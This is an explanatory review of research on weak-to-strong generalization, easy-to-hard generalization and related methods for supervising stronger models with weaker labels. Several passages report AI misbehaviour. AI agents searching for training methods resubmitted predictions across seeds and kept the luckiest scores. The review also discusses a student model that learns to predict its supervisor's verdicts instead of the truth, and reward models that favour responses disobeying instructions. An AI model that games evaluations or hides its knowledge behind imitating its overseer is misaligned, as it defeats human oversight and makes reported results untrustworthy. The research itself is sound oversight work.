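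EleutherAI suggests that plain fine-tuning may already elicit nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. If so, better elicitation wouldn't close all of the remaining gap, because part of it comes from what the ceiling model learned from true labels. EleutherAI also notes that results varied widely between datasets, so someone would have to check that a student had generalized as intended, using a source of truth better than the weak supervisor.

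### What the supervisor contributes

A supervisor can also know things that the student doesn't. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) examines how much this matters. It measures the similarity of two models by how much more often they give the same answer than their accuracy alone would produce. For example, two unrelated models that are each right on 90% of yes/no questions will agree on 82% of them by chance, so only agreement above 82% counts as similarity.

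The researchers paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion and trained all 12 pairs on 15 of the language tasks. The more a supervisor's answers differed from the student's at the start, the more the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation comes from accuracy, because a supervisor that is far more accurate than the untrained student will also differ from it more. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35. Similarity is therefore a useful but modest predictor, explaining about 12% of the remaining variation in gains.

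| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3% |
| Ceiling if the student also had the supervisor's extra knowledge | 89.2% |

These averages give a PGR of about 0.46. They also show that the signal was informative in the stricter sense, since the student finished 7.4 points above where it started. But the "weak" supervisor started out more accurate than the student because it had already trained on true labels for the task. It was weak only compared with what the student could become. A human supervising work they don't understand could be in a much worse position.

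To separate the two sources of improvement, Goel and colleagues sorted the test questions by which models answered them correctly. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the student trained on true labels got right, the student trained on weak labels was right 71.9% of the time. They attribute these successes to elicitation. On questions that the supervisor got right and the student trained on true labels got wrong, the student trained on weak labels was right 42.2% of the time, which they attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. The supervisor probably doesn't deserve credit for all of that 42.2%, because two copies of a model can differ on borderline yes/no questions just from randomness in training.

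Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 language models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, so any useful differences between models may be getting scarcer. Li and Cai give a theoretical reason to look beyond a supervisor's accuracy. When several supervisors are available, the mixture whose own error is smallest can be far from the best one for the student.

### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

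All the training described so far used labels that give the student an answer to learn. A comparison only shows which of two answers is better, and both can be worse than what the student would have written. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on such comparisons can still improve the student.

They started from a public set of preferences between chatbot answers and removed all answers from models about as good as their students or better. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the preferred answers lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Using the same data for direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, raised the score slightly, from 63.9 to 64.5.

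Geng and colleagues illustrated the mechanism in a toy experiment with a smaller Llama model, which wrote 5.9 bold headings per answer on average. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. But when they used DPO to make it prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, the average rose to 81.1, with almost every word turned into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and comparing answers with equal numbers of headings left it nearly unchanged. The student had learned the direction of the difference and followed it far beyond the data. A student can surpass its supervisors this way, but the comparisons contain no information about where to stop.

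The main experiment used Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for training chat models. In the original recipe, large models write the answers and GPT-4o picks the better ones, which costs about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead labeled answers from Qwen 2.5 3B as preferred and answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B as rejected, without judging individual answers. The 8B student's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original recipe.

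The 3B model was much better than the student at some things, including competition maths, so it may have passed on some of its own skill. An even weaker pair, the 1.5B and 0.5B models, provides clearer evidence. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the 1.5B model scored 66.2 and the student scored 76.0. After learning to prefer the 1.5B model's answers to the 0.5B model's, the student scored 79.8.

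The only supervision here was the rule that the bigger model's answer is better. This rule agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts 80.5% of the time, and its mistakes apparently did little harm. The explanation is that the difference between a better and a worse supervisor points towards the truth on average, even if both are poor, because errors they share cancel out. Geng and colleagues prove this for a simple linear classifier.

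However, training on a preference for a 72B model's answers over those of a 32B or 14B model made the student worse. Geng and colleagues observed that training lowered the probability of both answers in these cases, which they suspect is especially harmful when both are much better than the student's own. The method also needs the larger model's answers to be reliably better. If larger models were better at sounding right when they were wrong, the method would teach the student to do that too.

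### An automated search for better methods

Wen and colleagues had AI agents search on their own for training methods for the chat-preference task, and the agents raised the PGR from 0.23 to 0.97. The agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, worked in parallel for a combined 800 hours, sharing results and code, at a cost of about $18,000. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The researchers had earlier tuned four approaches by hand, including training on all the weak labels and training only on the confident ones.

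The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test data more like tuning data, so 0.97 may be too high. Tasks that the agents had not worked on provide better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 at checking maths answers and 0.47 at checking code, about double the best result from the human-tuned methods. The second-best method reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's judgements before training, which were much less accurate for code.

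Several of the methods need little from the supervisor. One of them, with a PGR of 0.93, searches the student's activations, without using any labels, for a direction that separates better answers from worse ones. The search doesn't show which end of that direction corresponds to better answers, so the method picks the end that agrees with most of the weak labels. It also uses the labels to decide which examples to emphasize, but it mainly needs the supervisor to be right more often than wrong.

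Another method, called EM Posterior, reached 0.78 by treating the weak labels as unreliable testimony:

1. Before training, the student compares each pair of answers several times, with different prompts and with the answers in both orders. The probabilities it gives to A and B become a prior, an initial estimate of which answer is better.
2. The method estimates how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of example, using clues such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the student agrees.
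3. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the supervisor's label to produce a corrected label.
4. The student trains on the corrected labels. Its new predictions then serve to re-estimate the supervisor's error rates and correct the labels again, for two rounds in total.

Suppose the student's prior gives A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor says B. On examples like this, the supervisor says B 60% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is. The corrected probability of A is

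(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73,

so the student's view prevails. If the student had started at 50%, the result would be 0.4, and the supervisor's label would stand.

This was the method that Wen and colleagues tried on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. (Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective method, but the technical post identifies it as EM Posterior, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have had this test.)

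Their explanation is that the model's initial preferences between the answers were too weak to correct the labels, as in the 50% case above. They suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew, because they only asked it to choose A or B in a single token. Letting it reason first might have produced a stronger prior, but they did not try this. They also warn that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the models and data they were developed on. But in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a project on problems such as deception and sycophancy, the best methods that AI agents found also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, although those methods did not have to extract a correct answer from a weak supervisor's labels.

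## Which of the supervisor's errors does the student copy?

Two supervisors with the same accuracy can produce very different students, because a student copies some errors more readily than others. Burns and colleagues showed this with a deliberately simple student. They ran science questions through a language model and recorded its activations, a long list of numbers for each question. The student was a linear classifier that used the whole list to answer yes or no. Each weak supervisor was a linear classifier that used only the first part of the list, so the student could copy the supervisor exactly by ignoring the other numbers.

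### Equal accuracy, different errors

A student trained on such a supervisor's labels hardly outperformed it, and agreed with it much more often than the supervisor was right. The researchers then made labels of the same accuracy by flipping true answers at random, and students trained on these were far more accurate than the labels. When they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 of the numbers, the student averaged out the flips but kept the supervisor's systematic errors, so it ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been without the flips.

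Burns and colleagues also made several sets of labels for their language datasets, each with the same accuracy as a real weak supervisor. Each set put the errors on a different group of questions: the longest, the shortest, a random selection, those a model trained on true labels was least sure about, or those it got right most confidently. PGR varied widely between the sets. Students learned errors on the longest questions much faster than they learned a real weak supervisor's errors. When the errors were random, the students' accuracy on the true labels often kept rising throughout training.

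One way to detect copying is to compare how often the student agrees with its supervisor to how often the supervisor is right. Suppose a supervisor answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly, and the student agrees with 76 of the correct answers and 12 of the wrong ones. Agreement is 88% and the student's accuracy is 84%, so the student is more accurate than its supervisor even though it copies most of the supervisor's errors. If it copied only 6 errors, agreement would fall to 82% and accuracy would rise to 90%. On yes/no questions, a student's accuracy exceeds its agreement with the supervisor exactly when it copies fewer than half of the errors. Burns and colleagues found accuracy above agreement in a handful of settings where their confidence loss worked best, but students trained in the ordinary way often agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right.

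### A student that predicts the supervisor

In the extreme case, the student learns to predict what the supervisor would say instead of answering the question. This worry comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center on how to get a superhuman model to reveal its knowledge, even under worst-case assumptions. In the report, a "human simulator" is a model that gives only the answers a human would give, so its own knowledge stays hidden.

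Suppose a reviewer labels 1,000 programs as safe or unsafe and gets 50 wrong. A student that correctly says whether each program is safe matches 950 labels, while a student that predicts the reviewer's verdict matches all 1,000. Training rewards matching the labels, so it favours the second student. Removing the 50 mistakes wouldn't solve the problem, because both students match all 950 remaining labels. The result would then depend on which behaviour is easier to learn, and the two would differ only on programs that the reviewer misjudges.

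Burns and colleagues made the supervisor as easy as possible to predict by adding its verdict to every question, in a sentence such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. This is a worst case, because a real student has to work out the supervisor's verdict for itself. But it suggests that the students in the main experiments did well partly because a small model's mistakes are hard to predict, which may not be true of a human's mistakes.

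### Errors the student cannot represent

In the simplest theory of copying, a student copies the errors it can represent and not the rest. Suppose a student learns to grade essays from typed transcripts, while its human supervisor grades the handwritten originals. The supervisor wrongly adds one point to long essays and takes one from short ones. The supervisor also adds two points for neat handwriting and takes off two for messy handwriting. If half the essays are long and half are neat, and neither length nor neatness is related to anything else, the supervisor's average squared error is 1² + 2² = 5.

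The student can learn the length bias because it is trained on transcripts, which vary in length. The transcripts don't include the handwriting, so with enough essays the handwriting bias averages out, and the student's error is 1. If the supervisor's biases were two points for length and one for handwriting, the supervisor's error would still be 5, but the student's would be 4.

The same argument works for any set of errors. Let f be the true grade and g = f + e the supervisor's grade, where e is the error. The student can learn any function in some space S (for example, all weighted sums of the features it sees). Training on squared error picks the function in S that is closest to g, which is the projection Pg. Because projection is linear,

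Pg = Pf + Pe.

The error e consists of a part inside S, Pe, and a part at right angles to S, Qe. Writing ‖·‖² for the average square over all inputs, Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖e‖² = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖².

If S contains the truth, then Pf = f, and the student's error is ‖Pe‖². In the essay example, the supervisor's error is 1 inside S and 4 outside it in the first case, and 4 inside and 1 outside in the second.

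If S doesn't contain the truth, even perfect labels leave the student with an error A = ‖f − Pf‖². Its error after training on the supervisor's labels is

A + ‖Pe‖².

Suppose good diagrams deserve some credit but the transcripts leave them out, and this gives A = 2. The student's error is then 2 + 1 = 3 in the first case and 2 + 4 = 6 in the second. These are the figures from Li and Cai's example of equally accurate supervisors. The student beats its supervisor only if the error it filters out is larger than A.

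A more capable student can therefore do worse. If it could read scans of the original essays, it would see the diagrams, and A would fall to zero. But it could also learn the handwriting bias, and its error would be 5 in both cases.

### Predicting the gain from disagreement

Measuring Pe requires the truth, but anyone can measure how much a trained student still disagrees with its labels. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call this disagreement the misfit and prove that

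student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

All three quantities are average squared differences. The theorem assumes that the student can represent the truth, that it finds the best possible fit to the labels, and that the functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two learnable functions is also learnable. The proof treats the truth, the labels and the trained student as the corners of a triangle. Since the student is the closest point to the labels in a convex set that contains the truth, the angle at the student is at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from the labels to the truth is therefore at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

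In the essay example without diagrams, the misfits are 4 and 1, the same amounts by which the error falls. With diagrams, the student also fails to learn the credit that the supervisor correctly gives for them. The misfits rise to 6 and 3, but the error falls by only 2 in the first case and rises by 1 in the second, because misfit counts everything in the labels that the student didn't learn, whether it was wrong or right. Charikar and colleagues account for this with an extra error term, which is small only if the student can come close to representing the truth.

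They tested the idea on artificial data and on predicting properties of molecules, such as solubility. In the molecule tests, small networks supervised a larger pretrained one, and the gain in accuracy closely followed the misfit. But when they swapped the supervisor and the student in the artificial tests, the misfit predicted how much accuracy the student lost. The same happened without a swap when both networks had little pre-training data, because the smaller supervisor then had the better representation. So disagreement is a good sign only if the student has a better representation of the task than the supervisor, and a larger student does not always have one.

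To choose among students trained by different supervisors, Charikar and colleagues also suggest picking the one with the smallest value of supervisor's error minus misfit. On one molecule dataset, this picked the best of eight students, with an error of 1.07 compared with 1.12 to 1.24 for the others. That student's error exceeded the upper limit of 0.90 given by the simple inequality, so the inequality's assumptions did not hold exactly. The rule requires some true labels to measure the supervisor's error.

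*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with the cross-entropy loss. They again need the set of students to be convex, which they say it isn't in most practical settings. For those settings, they study weighted mixtures of k models, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows.

### Inputs the supervisor does not label

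A supervisor who recognizes the limits of their competence might leave hard inputs unlabelled. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies when a student can still learn to handle those inputs, and when it can correct errors in the labels it does get.

Lang and colleagues' supervisor is a crude rule for film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", labels it negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise skips it. A student that only counts words could match this rule by learning those two words. It would then copy every error and have no basis for classifying the skipped reviews. Their student is instead a linear classifier trained on representations from a pretrained sentence model. The table gives the student's worst result over five training runs.

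| True label | Rule's error on reviews it labelled | Student's error on the same reviews | Student's error on skipped reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected many of the rule's errors on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the rule on positive ones. The student did much better than guessing on the reviews that the rule skipped.

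The theory explains both effects through neighbours, which here are paraphrases of a review. For the student to correct the supervisor's errors, it must usually give neighbours the same answer, and mislabelled inputs must have enough correctly labelled neighbours. Lang and colleagues call the second condition expansion and measure it by a factor c. If the student is right on a large enough share s of the correctly labelled inputs, the neighbours of the inputs it gets right must include more than a share c × s of the mislabelled inputs.

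Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong, c is 0.9, and the student answers 90% of the correctly labelled inputs correctly. The neighbours of those inputs make up more than 81% of the mislabelled ones. A student that always treats neighbours alike gets these right too, despite their labels. Its error is then less than

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 19% = 11.8%,

well below the supervisor's 20%. The full theorems allow for students that sometimes treat neighbours differently.

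Skipped inputs similarly need enough correctly labelled neighbours. A student that is wrong on many skipped inputs must then also be wrong on many of those neighbours, where it would disagree with the labels. With c = 0.5, a student wrong on 10% of the correctly labelled inputs can be wrong on at most about 20% of the skipped ones. Lang and colleagues get a tighter bound by also assuming that skipped inputs have enough mislabelled neighbours.

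The researchers generated paraphrases with language models to estimate expansion between correctly labelled and mislabelled reviews. The estimated factor was about 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones, which fits the student's better correction of the supervisor's errors on negative reviews. However, the procedure used the true labels, and the researchers could only approximate the worst case.

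The conditions are easier to meet for film reviews than for many tasks outside a supervisor's competence. A paraphrase of a review usually keeps its sentiment, even if it drops the word "horrible". A hard proof may have no easier version that is valid exactly when the original is. If a reviewer approves every program with a certain vulnerability, and the only close neighbours of those programs share it, the student has no correct labels nearby to learn from.

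### Choosing between supervisors

The projection theory has a surprising consequence for developers with several supervisors to choose from. Li and Cai consider a student trained on a weighted average of their labels. With two supervisors, weights w and 1 − w, and errors e₁ and e₂, the student's error is

A + w²‖Pe₁‖² + 2w(1 − w)⟨Pe₁, Pe₂⟩ + (1 − w)²‖Pe₂‖².

The term ⟨Pe₁, Pe₂⟩ is the average product of the two errors inside the student's space, and it is positive when they tend to point the same way. With more supervisors there is one such term for every pair. Errors outside the space don't appear in the formula at all, so a supervisor can be very inaccurate and still be the best choice. Here is an example of the kind that Li and Cai use in their proof:

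| | Error inside the student's space | Error outside it | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 0.01 | 9 | 9.01 |
| Supervisor 2 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

Supervisor 2 is about nine times as accurate as supervisor 1, but its labels add 1 to the student's error, while supervisor 1's add only 0.01. Suppose their errors are unrelated and a developer averages their labels. The weights that make the averaged labels most accurate give supervisor 2 about 90% of the weight, and the labels then add 0.81 to the student's error. The best weights for the student give supervisor 1 99%, and the labels then add only 0.0099. The first set of weights therefore adds about 80 times as much error as the second, and Li and Cai prove that this ratio can be arbitrarily large.

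Adding supervisors can also improve the labels without improving the student. Suppose two graders both favour long essays by one point, but one adds a point for neat handwriting and the other takes a point off. Averaging their grades cancels the handwriting bias and cuts the squared error from 2 to 1. A student that reads only transcripts can't see the handwriting, so it learns the same one-point bias towards long essays with or without the averaging.

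A developer also shouldn't choose a supervisor just because the student improves on it most. If the student can represent the truth, a supervisor with an error of 4 inside the space and 5 outside gives the student a larger gain than one with an error of 0.01 inside and 1 outside, but the second supervisor produces a far better student.

### Identical data, opposite decisions

The formula depends on the supervisors' errors, which nobody can calculate without the truth. Li and Cai show that unlimited unlabelled data doesn't solve this, using the two possible worlds mentioned at the start. In both worlds, each input has three independent features, u, z and v, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The student can use u and z but not v. The supervisors' labels are

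g₁ = 2u + z + v and g₂ = −2u + z − v,

so students trained on them learn 2u + z and −2u + z. The truth is u/2 + v in one world and −u/2 − v in the other.

| Truth | Supervisor 1's error | Error of its student | Supervisor 2's error | Error of its student | Best weight on supervisor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 | 11.25 | 8.25 | 5/8 |
| −u/2 − v | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3.25 | 4.25 | 3/8 |

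Supervisor 1's student leaves out v in both worlds. This makes the student worse than its supervisor in the first world, where v belongs in the answer, but helps in the second, where v has the wrong sign in the labels. The misfit is 1 in both worlds, so we can't use it to distinguish them.

The best weights are reversed too, and without true labels a developer can't tell which ones to use. Any rule for choosing weights will leave the student's expected error at least 0.25 above the best possible in one of the worlds. With equal weights, the student's error is 2.25 in both worlds, which is exactly 0.25 above the best possible and still lower than the better supervisor's, so averaging is a sensible choice here.

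A few true labels may be enough to do better. To choose weights for m supervisors, a developer needs at most m − 1 numbers that depend on the truth, however large the student is. In this example the only missing number is the average product of the truth and u, which is +0.5 in one world and −0.5 in the other. But randomly chosen labels can miss rare kinds of input. If a kind makes up 1% of the data, there is a 37% chance that 100 labels will include no examples of it.

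### Fine-tuned language models

Li and Cai assume squared error, a student whose output depends linearly on its labels, and the same training settings for every supervisor. A linear layer on top of a frozen language model can meet these conditions. Ordinary fine-tuning does not, because it changes the model's internal representation, so there is no fixed space of functions to project onto. Li and Cai test only synthetic data and leave open how often accuracy and value to the student diverge in practice.

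A large language model might also be able to represent almost any error its supervisor makes. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, plain fine-tuning should make the student imitate its supervisor perfectly. If so, students outperform their supervisors partly because training stops before they have learned all the errors. The projection theory is too simple for this case, because it assumes the student either copies an error component in full or removes it.

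Li and Cai's more general formula covers linear students that learn only part of each pattern, for example because training stops early. In the simplest case, the student learns half the value its labels give. If the true value is 1, the student answers 0.5 when trained on correct labels, but correctly answers 1 when its supervisor wrongly labels the value as 2. An error can therefore help a student by offsetting a weakness in its training.

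For fine-tuned language models, the order in which a student learns patterns may matter more than what it can represent. This would fit the rise and later fall in true accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw during training, and how quickly their students learned errors tied to question length. No theorem here predicts which human errors a given language model will learn early. If someone knows the right answers, a developer can look for these errors by testing the student on questions the supervisor got wrong and counting how often it repeats the supervisor's answer.

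## Can easy examples replace labels on hard ones?

Easy-to-hard generalization is when a student trained only on easy inputs also does well on hard ones. Training only on easy inputs mostly avoids teaching the student the supervisor's mistakes, but it also leaves the student with no examples of what to do on inputs where the supervisor would have failed.

In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Jan Leike, a co-author of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explains why training on easy examples might work. People can answer many questions, even if less accurately than a large model could. Training on those questions might teach the model to apply the concept "truth", which it could then apply to questions people can't answer. But a human simulator, which gives only the answers a person would give, would fit the same examples.

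### From school questions to college questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, mainly on Llama 2 70B, with questions ranging from third-grade science to college physics. They measured hardness in seven ways. Six reflect what is hard for people: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is how poorly smaller models predict the right answer. The hardest questions often differed from one measure to another, but the model did worse on harder questions by all seven.

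The researchers then compared three scores on hard questions: with no training, after training on easy questions, and after training on hard questions with true labels. "Training" here includes putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. Their measure is the supervision gap recovered, or SGR:

SGR = (easy − none) / (hard − none).

In the invented scores at the start, clean labels on easy questions raised the student's score from 66 to 74, and true labels on hard ones raised it to 84. The SGR is therefore 8/18, or 44%. Unlike PGR, SGR doesn't count what the student could already do.

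Hase and colleagues usually got a supervision gap recovered (SGR) between 70% and 100%, meaning that easy examples gave 70% to 100% of the improvement over an unsupervised baseline that hard examples gave. On the two science datasets, easy examples in the prompt worked as well as hard ones. The researchers also tried trivially simple examples in the same format, and the results depended on how hard the examples were, so the model was probably learning more than the format.

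Easy labels can even be the better choice when hard labels contain mistakes. In one test, Hase and colleagues gave hard questions twice the error rate of easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, training on the easy ones gave better results on hard questions. A 20% error rate is realistic, since experts score at most 72% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The mistakes were simulated, and real annotators' systematic errors would probably make training on hard labels work even less well.

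The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. On college science questions, SGR was 74% when the prompt contained eighth-grade questions and 57% when it contained third-grade ones.

### Learning to judge on easy problems

A developer can also use easy problems to train a reward model, which then scores the student's attempts at hard ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on MATH, a set of competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. The researchers used solutions only for levels 1 to 3 to train a generator, which writes solutions, and a reward model, which estimates whether each step is right.

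Sun and colleagues used the reward model's scores to choose among the generator's answers. Suppose the generator reaches the answer 12 in five solutions and 15 in three. A majority vote picks 12. If the reward model gives each of the five solutions 0.1 and each of the three 0.6, the totals are 0.5 and 1.8, so the weighted vote picks 15. Weighted votes beat majority votes, and by more on harder problems. With 1,024 attempts per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model got 52.5% of a 500-problem test right. A majority vote over 256 attempts got 46.0%.

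The same approach helped with programming. When a reward model trained only on introductory problems picked the best of 16 programs, the share of interview-level problems solved completely rose from 3.3% to 10.7%. The number of competition-level problems solved rose from zero to three out of 100.

Sun and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment doesn't show that the reward model's scores on hard problems taught the student much. Training with the reward model's scores on problems of all levels raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 28.8% to 34.0%, slightly above the previous best result from training on all levels (33.0%). But nearly all the improvement came on easy problems. On levels 4 and 5, accuracy rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, about three more problems out of roughly 260. A model trained with another algorithm, on easy problems only, did exactly as well.

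Reward models also become less reliable as problems get harder. *ProcessBench* (2024) tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a maths solution. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) reports ProcessBench scores for a reward model trained on human judgements of solutions to MATH problems. The model scored 68.2 on grade-school problems and 62.6 on MATH, but only 50.7 and 44.3 on two olympiad-level sets. GPT-4o, which had no such training, also fell from 79.2 on the grade-school problems to between 51 and 54 on the olympiad ones, so part of the drop comes from the difficulty of the problems.

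Checking only final answers would miss many of these mistakes. *ProcessBench* found a faulty step in 32.2% of the solutions with correct final answers on one olympiad-level set and in 51.8% on the other.

### Did the reward model learn the intended rule?

Good scores on harder problems don't prove that a reward model has learned what its developer wanted. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built 69 tests of whether reward models do learn this. In each test, they trained a reward model to pick which of two responses followed an instruction better, then tested it on a different kind of instruction. The results looked excellent at first. For example, a reward model based on LLaMA-30B and trained on Python programming chose correctly on 84% of questions about US history.

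The researchers then wrote tests in which the correct response differs from the kind people usually give. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks without using capitals, even though answering in capitals would earn the writer $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often gave higher scores to responses that disobeyed the instruction to get such a reward. They also gave higher scores to accurate answers when the instruction was explicitly to give inaccurate ones.

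The simple rule of picking whichever response is more predictable as text matched the trained model's choices on 70% of test examples, but those choices were correct on only 66%. Larger models did better on the ordinary tests but not on the tricky ones. Clymer and colleagues also tried seven training methods on 15 of the most challenging tests, and even the best method was close to chance or worse on six.

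A model may therefore have the concept that Leike hopes to extend and still learn a different one. Clymer and colleagues suspect that models favour features common in their pre-training text, though they consider their evidence for this weak.

### Difficult for whom?

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, got much less encouraging results than Hase and colleagues. They measured difficulty using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It assigns an ability θ to each model and a difficulty β to each question, so that the chance of a correct answer is

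P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

Kordi and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model from the answers of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and one whose ability is 2 points higher has an 88% chance. They sorted each benchmark's questions into ten groups by difficulty and fine-tuned models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time.

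Training on an easy group often helped with groups of similar difficulty, but the benefit shrank as the difficulty gap grew. On much harder groups, the fine-tuned model sometimes did worse than it had before training. Training on the hardest questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either.

Some of the disagreement with Hase and colleagues may come from how difficulty is measured. Kordi and colleagues found little relation between difficulty for models and most human measures of it. Labels go wrong on questions that are hard for people, but how well the student model generalizes probably depends more on which questions are hard for the model. If college questions are hard for people to label but only slightly harder for the model than school questions, easy labels may be enough. That can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also got good results with their model-based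 measure. But they only compared the easiest 30% of questions with the hardest 30%, which is much coarser than using ten groups.

The training method also matters. Kordi and colleagues used plain fine-tuning on already post-trained models, with fewer than 80 examples per group on the smallest benchmark, so some of the losses may be damage from fine-tuning. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easy planning problems improved results on harder ones with every method except plain fine-tuning. The best method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the student's own answers to the same question. Accuracy still fell as the problems became more complex.

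Easier versions of hard problems can help too. In reinforcement learning, a student learns nothing from a problem it never solves, because it gets no reward. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrote such problems in simpler forms, and up to 18.9% of the hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1–4% for earlier methods. But the rewards came from checking answers, so the method makes known answers more useful rather than replacing them.

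Given these results, labels on easy examples are a reasonable choice when the gap in difficulty is modest, especially with reinforcement learning, but a risky one when the gap is large. A developer can't measure the gap just by asking people how hard the questions are.

### Many weak labels or a few good ones?

Sometimes people can label hard inputs correctly, but only at great expense. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) studied how to spend a fixed budget when a good label costs $1 and a weak one costs $0.10. The prices are fictitious and represent a ten-to-one ratio. The weak labels came from a model with half a billion parameters. The student, Llama 3 8B, trained on the weak labels first and then on the good ones.

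| Budget | Best accuracy | Best share of weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With $257, a developer could buy 257 good labels or 2,570 weak ones, but a mixture worked best. A mixture with 90% weak labels would contain about 1,220 weak labels and 135 good ones. Mallen and Belrose explain that weak labels help at first because they push the student in roughly the right direction. After enough of them, more weak labels add little, and the money is better spent on good ones. At this budget, using the good labels on questions where the partly trained student was least certain raised accuracy from 77% to 79%.

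More capable students seem to need fewer good labels. On a multiple-choice exam, 1,024 good labels did not reliably bring out what Llama 3 8B knew, but 256 brought out most of what the 70B version knew. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with only ten. If this pattern continues, developers training strong models should usually prefer a few careful labels to many careless ones, provided that someone can supply careful labels at all. (If nobody can judge the work unaided, assistance for the supervisor may be the only way to get them.)

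### Training without outside labels

If a few labels are enough to bring out what a model already knows, perhaps none are necessary. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM), in which a pre-trained model labels the data itself and then trains on its own labels. Its score for a set of labels D is

U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D).

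The sum measures how well the model can predict each label yᵢ from the input xᵢ and the other labels. I(D) counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose the claims are 2 + 2 = 4, 2 + 2 = 5, 3 + 3 = 6 and 3 + 3 = 7. If they are labeled true, false, true and false, the model can guess each label from the other three because all four labels match whether the arithmetic is correct. If it gives each label a probability of 0.9, the log probabilities sum to 4 × ln 0.9 ≈ −0.42. The labels true, false, false and true follow no obvious pattern. If the model gives each of those a probability of 0.5, the sum is about −2.77. The contradiction term rules out labeling both 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 2 = 5 true. Without it, the method could get a high score by giving every claim the same label.

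Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example and lets the model choose the label that best fits the existing ones.
3. It resolves any contradictions by changing labels in whichever way gives the highest score.
4. It keeps the new set if the score has risen. If the score has fallen, it usually rejects the change but sometimes accepts it, which helps it escape from a poor early choice.

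The table compares the results with those from outside labels on four tasks.

| Task | Outside labels | Accuracy with outside labels | Accuracy with ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | True answers | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Recognizing common misconceptions | True answers | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | One human annotator per item | 65.5% | 68.0% |
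| Telling whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | Authors' own descriptions | 80.5% | 79.7% |

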